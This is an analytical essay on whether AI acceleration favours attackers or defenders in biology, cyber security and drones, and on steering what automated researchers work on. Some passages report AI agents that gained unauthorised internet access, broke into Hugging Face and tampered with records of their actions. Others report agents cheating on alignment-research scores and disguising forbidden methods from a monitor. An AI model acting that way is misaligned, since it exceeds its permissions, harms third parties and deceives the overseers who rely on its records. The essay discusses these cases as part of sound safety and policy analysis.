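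A vaccine platform might be developed five years before cheap pathogen design and need two years to come into wide use. At today's pace, it would be in wide use three years before the danger arrives. If research speeds up by a factor of k but deployment still takes two years, the lead shrinks to 5/k years. When k is 2.5, the lead is two years, and the platform comes into wide use just as the danger arrives. When k is 10, the lead is six months, and people go unprotected for 18 months.

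| Acceleration factor k | How long a five-year lead lasts | Margin with a two-year lag | Margin with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 3 years to spare | 4.5 years to spare |
| 2.5 | 2 years | none | 18 months to spare |
| 10 | 6 months | 18 months short | none |
| 40 | 6 weeks | 22.5 months short | 4.5 months short |

Protection still arrives in time if progress speeds up by a factor of at most 2.5, which is the lead divided by the lag. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a compressed decade with a much higher average factor of ten. The danger also keeps growing during the gap. In 18 months at ten times today's pace, pathogen design would advance as much as it would in 15 years at today's pace, so the platform might be out of date by the time it was ready.

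Cutting the lag fourfold, to six months, closes the gap at a factor of ten. Whether that is possible depends on what causes the two-year lag. For example, planning and approval might take eight months, building a factory and making the first stocks ten, and delivery six. If AI made planning and approval instant and halved the factory time, the lag would still be 11 months. If a government had also built a general-purpose factory and filled it with supplies beforehand, only the six months of delivery would remain. Preparation can remove some delays that AI cannot, provided people know roughly what they will need to make.

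The calculation assumes that AI speeds up both fields by the same factor, which may be too optimistic. If AI speeds up work on the danger much more than work on the platform, the platform's lead can disappear before the lag begins.

In 2002, Bostrom allowed for the lag between inventing a technology and using it. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he wants people to deploy defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers can attack with it. A danger known to one careful laboratory is less urgent than one that thousands of people can buy, so keeping a dangerous technology in few hands can give defenders more time even after someone has invented it.

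### Viruses and vaccines

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But Chan and colleagues, citing a 2025 RAND report, point out that a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture and ship every dose of a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

A hypothetical outbreak in a country of 60 million people starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days. After 60 days, about 410,000 people have caught the virus. After 90 days, the total is about 26 million, ignoring the slowdown as the virus runs out of people to infect. Clinics that can give 500,000 doses a day would need four months to reach everyone. Even if the first doses arrived on day 60, the clinics would have vaccinated only 15 million people by day 90.

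Speed still helps a great deal here. Getting the first doses on day 60 instead of day 90 means starting with one sixty-fourth as many infections. But once AI has cut vaccine design from a few weeks to an hour, faster design can save at most another hour. The remaining time goes on trials, manufacture and injections.

Having the better AI may not be enough for defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, though it fits the difference between viruses and vaccines.

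Masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection suffer less from this problem. Masks and air filters already exist and work against many airborne viruses, including ones nobody has seen before, so people can start deploying them today. A stockpile cuts the deployment lag for masks to the time it takes to hand them out and persuade people to wear them.

These measures can shrink an outbreak without stopping every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once the measures prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Air filters that prevented half of them would reduce new infections per person to 1.5, and masks that prevented 40% of the rest would reduce them to 0.9. But if each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same filters and masks would only reduce that to three, and the outbreak would keep growing quickly. Early detection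 would then give people more time to respond but wouldn't stop the spread. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak 20 days sooner means facing a sixteenth as many cases.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how these defences might work together in 2042. Sewage monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, and most buildings filter their air. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. About 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, presents this as a goal and gives no measurements of how much filtering reduces transmission. Nearly everything that saves lives in the story was in place before the virus arrived. Fitting filters in millions of buildings could take much longer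 than designing a vaccine, so a country that waits for the outbreak will get little protection from them.

Governments could also lengthen the lead by slowing dangerous research. Guerra, who works on biosecurity at RAND, told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that biological data is mostly open because scientists collect it to make discoveries and save lives. She would spend heavily on collecting more of it, but let only legitimate scientists use the datasets that would help an attacker most. Suppose the vaccine platform is ten years away at today's pace, with a fixed two-year lag before wide use, and the danger is 15 years away. A tenfold speedup of both fields gives a lead of six months. If restricting data limited the dangerous work to a fivefold speedup, the danger would arrive after three years instead of 18 months, and the platform would be in wide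 use just in time. The same restrictions could also slow useful research.

### When more investment favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in some kinds of conflict greater capability helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Someone looking only at biology might conclude that it always helps the attacker.

Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border achieves little because an attacker can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful. In 1940, Germany got past the Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications, by going through Belgium, where the line did not extend. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France left the gap. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have done considerably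 better.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If both sides find flaws at random, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero days. For a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds ten, the attacker ends up with nine that the defender missed. If AI makes both sides five times as productive, each finds 50 and the attacker has 25. If it then doubles their productivity again, each finds all 100 and the attacker has none.

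AI that finds flaws could make software less secure for a while and then much more secure. A faster pace might help by shortening the dangerous period. Garfinkel and Dafoe also mention that defenders might have an advantage from the beginning. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw as a zero day if the defender has also found it.

The result depends on the defender being able to find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes nobody adds new flaws, but AI now writes a great deal of code, and some of it will contain mistakes. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them, the last stage never comes. The model also treats the conflict as a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect several rounds would give a similar pattern, but they had not studied this closely.

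The model's most important omission for the question of pace is deployment lag. In the model, a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it, but in reality someone has to write a patch, and then every organisation that uses the program has to test and install it.

### Patches and head starts

Chan and colleagues expect that in cyber security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and so keep pace with each other. They add in a note that human procedures could still slow defenders down. An AI might write a patch in minutes, but a hospital may not want to install it until staff have checked that it doesn't interfere with patient monitors.

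Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, look at organisations whose cyber security is well behind the best, and stress that any advantage for defence depends on companies investing in it. Some protection reaches customers with little effort on their part, for example when Apple secures its devices or Google secures the servers it rents to other companies. But many of those customers also run their own software, which nobody else will fix for them. Phones could therefore become easier to defend while a water company with a 15-year-old control program becomes easier to attack.

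In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI were supposed to work separately on cyber security tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that AI systems can break into a real company, but weaker evidence that attackers are ahead of defenders overall, because a successful break-in gets far more attention than an attack that a well-patched system stops.

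Staged access is one way to give defenders more time. A developer with a model that is very good at finding flaws can give it first to the organisations that maintain widely used software, and to everyone else later. Anthropic already stages access to biology help in a similar way.

In the program with 100 flaws, if everyone gets the model on the same day and each side finds 90 flaws, attackers can use all 90 of theirs until people install the patches, and about nine after that. If defenders get the model first and finish patching before anyone else has it, attackers only ever have about nine. Staged access leaves the same number of zero days in the end, but it removes the period when attackers can use all 90.

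A head start for defenders works only if it lasts at least as long as they need to find the flaws, fix them and install the patches. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. With that lead, a cloud company that needs two months would finish in time, but a group of hospitals that needs seven would be exposed for three months once attackers had an open model of the same quality.

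The head start could also shrink. If open models stay the same amount of progress behind and AI advances ten times as fast, a four-month lead becomes 12 days. Open models might instead fall further behind if the leading companies automate their research and share little of it. Head starts can last much longer in the chip industry, where the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. Several people in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is very hard to copy, and he thinks it might take well over a decade. Catching up with a model is probably much easier, so staged access is likely to give a head start of months rather than years.

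Staged access also requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. The obvious choices are large software companies, which need the help least. A water company could end up waiting for access along with the attackers, unless the developer or a government finds and fixes the flaws on its behalf. Staged access also does nothing about a model's behaviour before release, as when agents still inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

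*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side AI favours is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. This is sensible advice for a company deciding whether to patch its software, but a developer deciding when to release a model also needs to know which side can act on the release sooner, because it may help both.

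### Drones and the cost of stopping them

Both sides have to manufacture drones, so the attacker lacks the advantage that a self-copying virus would give. The usual worry about drones is cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that a well-coordinated swarm might overwhelm a target's defences for orders of magnitude less than the cost of a modern fighter jet or warship. If each drone cost $1,000, a hypothetical price, 10,000 of them would cost $10 million, or 0.5% of the price of a $2 billion ship.

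That comparison shows why someone would want to attack, but it doesn't show who would win. The defender cares about what it costs to stop each drone, and this depends heavily on how the defence works. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missile defence that gives a first estimate. If an attacker sends A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of hitting its target, and each missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q, then the expected number of hits is

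Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has an independent 50% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. To keep the expected number of hits below one, a defender facing 100 missiles needs seven interceptors for each, or 700 in total. Against 1,000 missiles, the defender needs ten for each, or 10,000 in total. A tenfold increase in the attack therefore requires about fourteen times as many interceptors. Even if an interceptor costs only as much as a missile, the defender spends seven times as much as the attacker in the smaller battle and ten times as much in the larger one.

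In the model, the defender fires everything at once. If the defender could instead see which attackers were still flying and try again, an average of two interceptors per attacker would be enough, however many attackers came. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones may be better suited to this than missiles, since a defending drone can hover near the target, coordinate with others and take on several attackers in turn. Enough drones might fill the surrounding airspace without gaps. Interceptor missiles seem unlikely to do this, because they would get in each other's way and might destroy one another.

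They therefore expect larger numbers to favour attack in missile warfare, however many missiles each side has. They consider it "plausible but far from certain" that very large numbers of drones would eventually favour defence, and add that guns or other weapons might matter more than defending drones. If a gun can shoot down a drone with a few dollars' worth of ammunition, the $1,000 drone is expensive by comparison. Nobody can settle the cost comparison without knowing which of these defences will work against a large swarm.

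Even if defence wins in the end, somebody has to build the defending swarms first. An attacker needs one swarm and can choose where to send it, while a country with 50 important sites might need to defend them all. Production could also grow quickly. If it doubles every three months on both sides, a country that starts six months late will have only a quarter as many drones as its rival. The gap would narrow in relative terms if growth slowed, but an attack might come before then.

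### The case for building defences first

Buterin wants to counter these dangers by deliberately speeding up defensive technology. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. d/acc resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin adds that defences should work without anyone having to trust whoever is in charge.

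He has two reasons for this. First, where attack is easy, someone can offer to protect everyone and then stay in power permanently. Second, the authorities can be wrong. He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air. A mistake like that lengthens the deployment lag for clean air, because few people will pay for filters while officials are telling them to wash their hands. Staged access to AI models looks weaker from this point of view, since it relies on a company to choose the right defenders.

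Buterin also observes that technologies that help people survive often help them live better. Solar panels and batteries, for example, support clean growth and supply power if an attack disables the grid. Such defences are more likely to be ready in time, because people will buy something useful in ordinary life without waiting for proof of a threat. Air filters that also prevent colds are easier to sell than ones that only matter in a pandemic.

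The objection from his critics that he finds most compelling is that building all these defences might be a good plan for the next 50 years, but AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. If owners fit better air filters only when they replace a ventilation system, about once every 20 years, only 30% of buildings would have them after six years. People dealt with acid rain after years of visible damage. This worked because the damage built up slowly, but waiting for visible damage would fail with engineered pandemics if the first is also the worst.

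Buterin accepts much of this. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which would lengthen the lead by slowing AI. He thinks people working with wartime urgency could get a lot done in that time. He may be right about factories and stockpiles, since governments can pay for those directly. Urgency seems less likely to help with a defence that nobody has invented yet, unless some AI research continued during the pause.

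He also suggests holding owners legally liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give the water company a reason to replace its old control program, which better patches alone do not. But courts mostly act after the damage, and a small utility could not pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would work mainly through insurers refusing to cover badly protected systems. Insurers could start refusing as soon as the law passed, but the utility might still need a year or two to replace the program.

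## Choosing what automated researchers work on

Buterin's plan depends on many separate people choosing to work on defences. If AI did the research, one company could move the equivalent of millions of researchers to a different question by changing the AI's instructions. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) predicts that changing research priorities will become as easy as shifting spending on computing power. The people in charge would then have much finer control over which inventions come first.

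They could divide computing power differently between questions, or have AI systems refuse some questions altogether. They could also prepare data and tests in advance for the questions they most want answered.

### Dividing computing power

Suppose a vaccine platform and cheap pathogen design are each ten years away at today's pace. If AI researchers split their computing power equally between the two fields and make both ten times as fast, both technologies arrive after one year. If vaccines instead get 80% of the computing power and pathogen research gets 20%, the platform arrives after about eight months and pathogen design after two years, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's rule that the pace rises with research effort to the power of 0.75. The vaccine platform then arrives more than 15 months before pathogen design, with the same total computing power. This calculation ignores laboratory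 work, which would limit both fields.

Companies can change the split quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, fell by 59% on Astra-class models and rose by 17% on other models. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. So a company that restricts one kind of research also needs to decide what its computers will do instead, because researchers will quickly find another use for them.

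Giving protective research more computing power means taking it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computers between safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers. Taking computers from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models, while taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Gan finds that it is better to take computers from customers if they have a lot to gain from the company finishing its capability research. Otherwise it makes sense to take some from capability research too.

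In Gan's main scenario, taking computers from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. Both the starting risk and the rate at which safety research reduces it are assumptions, so the results mainly show that how computers are allocated could matter a great deal.

Governments could influence the split without running the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, grants of computing power, prizes, and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that nobody has made yet).

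### Refusing some questions

People can still work at their own pace on questions that AI systems refuse. In the example above, suppose AI makes vaccine research ten times as fast but refuses everything that would help with pathogen design. The platform arrives after one year, when the danger is still nine years off. No realistic division of computing power would produce as large a gap, but the gap depends on every capable system refusing and on vaccine research not revealing how to make pathogens.

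Anthropic's public Fable models already refuse to help with much of virology, while approved biomedical organisations can use the less restricted Mythos. But filters for customers may not cover the AI agents that a company runs internally. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have tools to detect internal agents that badly misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.

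### Preparing data and tests

People can also collect data before AI is good enough to use it, so that a helpful tool is ready as soon as models can support it. Forethought gives the example of AI that helps decision-makers avoid big mistakes. People could prepare for it by collecting mistakes that others have already identified. Scientists who want AI to take over part of their field could save the working notes and conversations they normally throw away.

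Good tests have a similar effect, because developers can train an AI to improve at whatever they can score automatically. A reliable test of negotiating skill would probably lead to better negotiation tools. Forethought warns in a note that training for one test can also improve an AI's performance on other tasks, and would prefer tests where this happens less.

### Restricting some AI capabilities and encouraging others

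Differential AI development means slowing dangerous AI capabilities and speeding up those that help people deal with the dangers. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies this idea to proposals for countries to build advanced AI together. Under most such proposals, only the joint project could train AI using more than a certain amount of computation.

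The note proposes restricting much less. The project would have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at the ability to automate much of AI research or chip design, or to produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The note's greatest concern is AI research, because automating it could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a company's small lead into a decisive one.

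In one version, companies would need a permit for every large training run. In another, they wouldn't need a permit, but building a prohibited system would be illegal. Only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so inspectors could test each model several times during training or work inside the company. The author thinks such a law could work without an exact list of prohibited capabilities, just as laws against financial fraud work without describing every possible fraud.

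Governments would meanwhile encourage "artificial wisdom", which includes AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that both sides want, and teaching decision-makers about new developments. They could fund these tools through grants, prizes and advance market commitments, or have the international project build them. Ideally, AI would become superhuman in these narrow areas before anyone built more general or more dangerous systems.

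A blanket ban on large training runs would stop these tools along with the dangerous ones. The author also expects companies to accept the narrower restrictions more readily, since they could still do advanced research and profit from it. Countries outside the project would get many of the benefits of AI and so have less reason to race. Some tools are useful even in a rival's hands. For example, the United States and a rival would both gain if each had AI that was good at finding treaties they would both want to sign.

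The note acknowledges that the rules might miss some dangerous capabilities and that somebody might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one, but says the benefits could justify slightly more risk. A more basic problem is that the helpful and dangerous capabilities may be hard to separate. A chess program can only play chess, but good policy advice takes broad knowledge and reasoning, and today's leading AI systems are general models that also write code. One reader asked where the line would fall for AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. The comparison with fraud doesn't settle this, because a company could cross the line just by trying to build a better programming assistant.

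The restriction would also be much harder to introduce now, since OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The restriction looks more practical for engineered pathogens, because few customers have a legitimate need for AI that can make them.

### Tools that arrive a few months sooner

*AI Tools for Existential Security* focuses on speeding up helpful AI, because one group can often do that alone, while delaying a harmful application is more likely to require wide agreement. Forethought recommends three kinds of tools. The first helps people understand what is happening, for example through better forecasts and fact-checking. The second helps them cooperate. For example, an AI arms inspector might confirm that a country is keeping to a treaty without revealing the country's military secrets. The third addresses a particular danger, for example by automating alignment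 research or detecting an outbreak early.

Companies will usually build a profitable tool soon after it becomes possible, so outside help might bring it forward by only weeks or months. Forethought thinks people could speed up neglected tools by many months or even years. It argues, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that even a small speed-up could let a protective tool arrive before the danger it addresses.

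AI also improves so fast that a tool based on an old model can be far worse than one based on a new one. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, a tool that uses a six-month-old model will handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest model can. A government department that takes six months to approve new software would always be this far behind. Forethought therefore recommends easier adoption, in addition to better data and more computing power.

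Forethought suggests that about 30% of people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that the share could later exceed half. These figures are judgements, and the argument for small head starts is still mostly theoretical. Forethought also warns that tools for better coordination might help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

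### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Automated alignment research has been tested more thoroughly than most of these ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten common faults in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

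For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods. The copies tested these methods on a small model and shared their results with each other. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes, and the work on each fault lasted up to 48 hours.

Three to five public tests measured each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but none on a third therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's general abilities. Another copy of Claude read the code before each attempt and blocked methods that used the test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

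According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker AI could improve a stronger one. Companies will need this if their models become better than people at alignment research. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task of improving an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

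The study also gave 28 human researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. They proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one every time. But the people could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The AI's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck made it look somewhat better than it was. For deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% for Claude's best results and 20% for all the human proposals, but when it compares the best of each, Claude's method is 20% better. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct comparison between people and AI. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people then refine them.

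The search cost about $4 per hour for each AI researcher, compared with $150 for each human. This is good evidence that more computing power can speed up alignment research on faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues originally called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title describes the results more accurately.

Without a test, the agents can't measure whether they are making progress. Some faults may also appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each attempt at a fix would take much longer to check. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. More computing power alone would not solve that problem, so people also need to develop better tests.

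### Who sets the priorities now

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities." High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text and code its researchers' AI agents produce, which is consistent with that claim.

Companies may be tempted to hand over more of these decisions to AI. Chen and colleagues ran their AI researchers 30 times with a human idea as a starting point and 30 times without one, and found that the human ideas didn't improve the results. That supports letting AI choose its own methods but not its own questions, because in both cases people had already decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

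Few figures exist on how much AI research goes towards protection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's 6% estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. About 12% of the computing power for AI research and development went to AI-driven work, but this comes from a separate breakdown that doesn't show how much safety research AI was doing. If AI drove the same share of safety work as of everything else, AI-driven safety work would have used less than 1% of the total. These figures cover only one company for one week.

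Protection can use a lot of computing power without being research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new safeguards, which include more monitoring of AI by other AI, to add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how AI developers allocate their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how outsiders could check such figures. Companies would log how much computing power each job used, which model it involved and what it was for. Dean and Larsen think basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Their categories separate research on AI capabilities from other uses. To help influence the order in which other technologies arrive, auditors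 would also need to know what the research was about, such as whether a biology project was studying vaccines or ways to make viruses spread faster.

### The call not to create mirror life

People can also decide that nobody should develop a technology. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that the human immune system would have little defense against such bacteria. The viruses that normally limit bacterial populations probably couldn't infect them either, so they might spread through soil and water as well as people and animals.

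In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group included two Nobel laureates and the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. They thought such organisms were at least a decade away and asked funders not to support attempts to create them. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

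Neither the scientists nor the UNESCO committee can force anyone to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit mirror bacteria as weapons, but it has no inspectors and doesn't clearly rule out making the bacteria for peaceful research. So restraint depends mainly on scientists and funders choosing to cooperate.

Mirror life is a relatively easy case for restraint, because few people have the skills to work towards it and no company depends on it. Drug developers can also make useful mirror molecules chemically, without creating a living mirror cell. Even so, scientists disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help make these molecules but would also be a major step towards a mirror organism.

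AI could make this restraint much less reliable. It could do ten years of the relevant research in one if it made the work ten times as fast. It could also supply skills that only a few specialists have now, so a group that never agreed to the moratorium could work without those specialists. But if the few companies with the best AI all had their systems refuse to help build mirror organisms, they could keep some of the difficulty that exists now. Such a refusal should be easier to apply than most restrictions in biology, because very few legitimate projects need a whole mirror cell.

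### Competitors and open models

No company controls most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company that stops its own dangerous research may therefore delay such research only slightly.

A company acting alone can do more by speeding up a protective technology than by slowing a dangerous one. Suppose it has 15% of the world's AI computing power, and all developers give 5% of theirs to a protective technology that is due in a year. If the company moves another third of its computing power to this work, it doubles the worldwide effort, and by the same rule as before, the technology arrives in about seven months. If the company instead stops working on a dangerous technology that is due in a year, and it had been contributing 15% of the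 effort, that technology is delayed by less than two months.

Governments might also be able to agree on a few questions that no AI system should help with. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on limiting the speed of self-improving AI.

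A refusal by the leading companies delays a technology only until open models catch up. Edwards and Emberson estimated that lag at four months. That could be enough time to finish a protective tool that is nearly ready, but it won't delay mirror life by decades.

### Harmless research with harmful uses

Vaccine researchers might discover how a virus escapes the immune system, and somebody else could use that knowledge to make a more dangerous virus. Suppose again that the platform and pathogen design are each ten years away, and that AI makes vaccine research ten times as fast but refuses to work on pathogens. If progress on vaccines didn't help with pathogen design at all, pathogen design would arrive nine years after the platform. If half of that progress also counted as progress on pathogen design, the gap would be only eight months, and if a tenth did, it would be four years.

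Researchers could lengthen the gap by stopping the riskiest vaccine work as soon as the platform is ready. Even if half the progress carried over to pathogen design, that capability would still be four years away at human speed. Stopping would be difficult because scientists would have good reasons to continue, such as developing vaccines for more diseases.

Alignment research has a similar problem, because methods that make a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful for AI research. In Gan's model, a company loses little by committing to an allocation before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances AI capabilities.

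### AI systems that ignore the agenda

Choosing a question for AI researchers doesn't guarantee that they will work on it honestly. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but some tried to disguise a method they knew was against the rules. None of these methods became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the study's monitor caught most of the cheating because agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

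Cheating on a score wastes computing power, but it doesn't change what the agents are working on. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something worse by abandoning their assigned task. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could also secretly corrupt the development of its successors, which might then pursue aims that nobody chose. Large groups of agents may need closer supervision than single agents. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reports that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

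### Power over the agenda

Whoever directs most of the world's automated researchers could decide which diseases they work on first and which countries get new weapons. An international project with a monopoly on automated AI research would make these choices easier to enforce, but it would also give its leaders enormous power. Chan and colleagues point out that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favoured.

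Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would limit such powers to cases where automated AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold. Governments would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies, and are still unsure whether intervening would do more good than harm.

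Prizes and advance market commitments spread the power more widely, because a funder chooses the problem but lets anyone try to solve it. Several governments and charities could fund different problems at once. But a prize for a vaccine doesn't stop a company from researching something dangerous with its own money. If companies published how they divide their computing power among research areas, outsiders could at least see what they are doing. But if the public learned that safety research got 6% of a company's computing power and wanted it to get 12%, they would still have to persuade the company or pass a law.

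## The gap between inventing a technology and using it

A government with no influence over what AI companies research may still influence what happens to the results. For example, if cheap pathogen design were invented a year before the vaccine platform, its inventors could withhold it until clinics had the vaccines. The vaccines would then come into use first, despite being invented second. How often this could work depends on who can stop a technology from leaving the laboratory.

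### The steps after invention

Suppose engineers think of a lamp that kills viruses in the air without harming people. Different people control each of the steps still needed: working out the details, building a lamp that works, convincing a safety regulator, finding a factory, and persuading schools and offices to install it.

| Stage | What happens | Who can hold it back | Who can speed it up |
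|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Somebody works out how to make it | The developer, by keeping it secret | Funders, and whoever directs the AI researchers |
| Prototype | Somebody builds one that works | Laboratories, and suppliers of special materials | Owners of test sites and automated laboratories |
| Approval | A regulator decides whether people may use it | Regulators, legislators and courts | The same bodies, through emergency rules or clear standards |
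| Production | Factories make enough of it | Factory owners, suppliers, and governments that control exports | Governments and charities that order in advance |
| Adoption | People start using it and change how they work | Customers, employers, doctors and insurers | Whoever pays for it or trains people to use it |

Holding a technology back is simpler than speeding it up, because blocking any one stage stops it. If a new lamp takes two years to approve and ten to install, a regulator can stop it by refusing approval, but approving it twice as fast would save only one year out of twelve.

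### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this gap. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "invention" for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the products that developers build with them. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new ways of running companies. The paper uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades.

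They think each stage has its own speed limit. Invention can be very fast, but innovation is slower where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use and can expand it only gradually. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of cars on the road while they still drove badly.

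Diffusion is slowest where safety matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be sensible. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is information that comes too late for an early warning.

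Organisations change slowly even when no safety rule delays them. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and then hire and train workers differently.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people have many chances to act after an invention. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and harms occur when people deploy it, so policy should focus more on deployment than on how fast AI improves. They think this would be true even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI.

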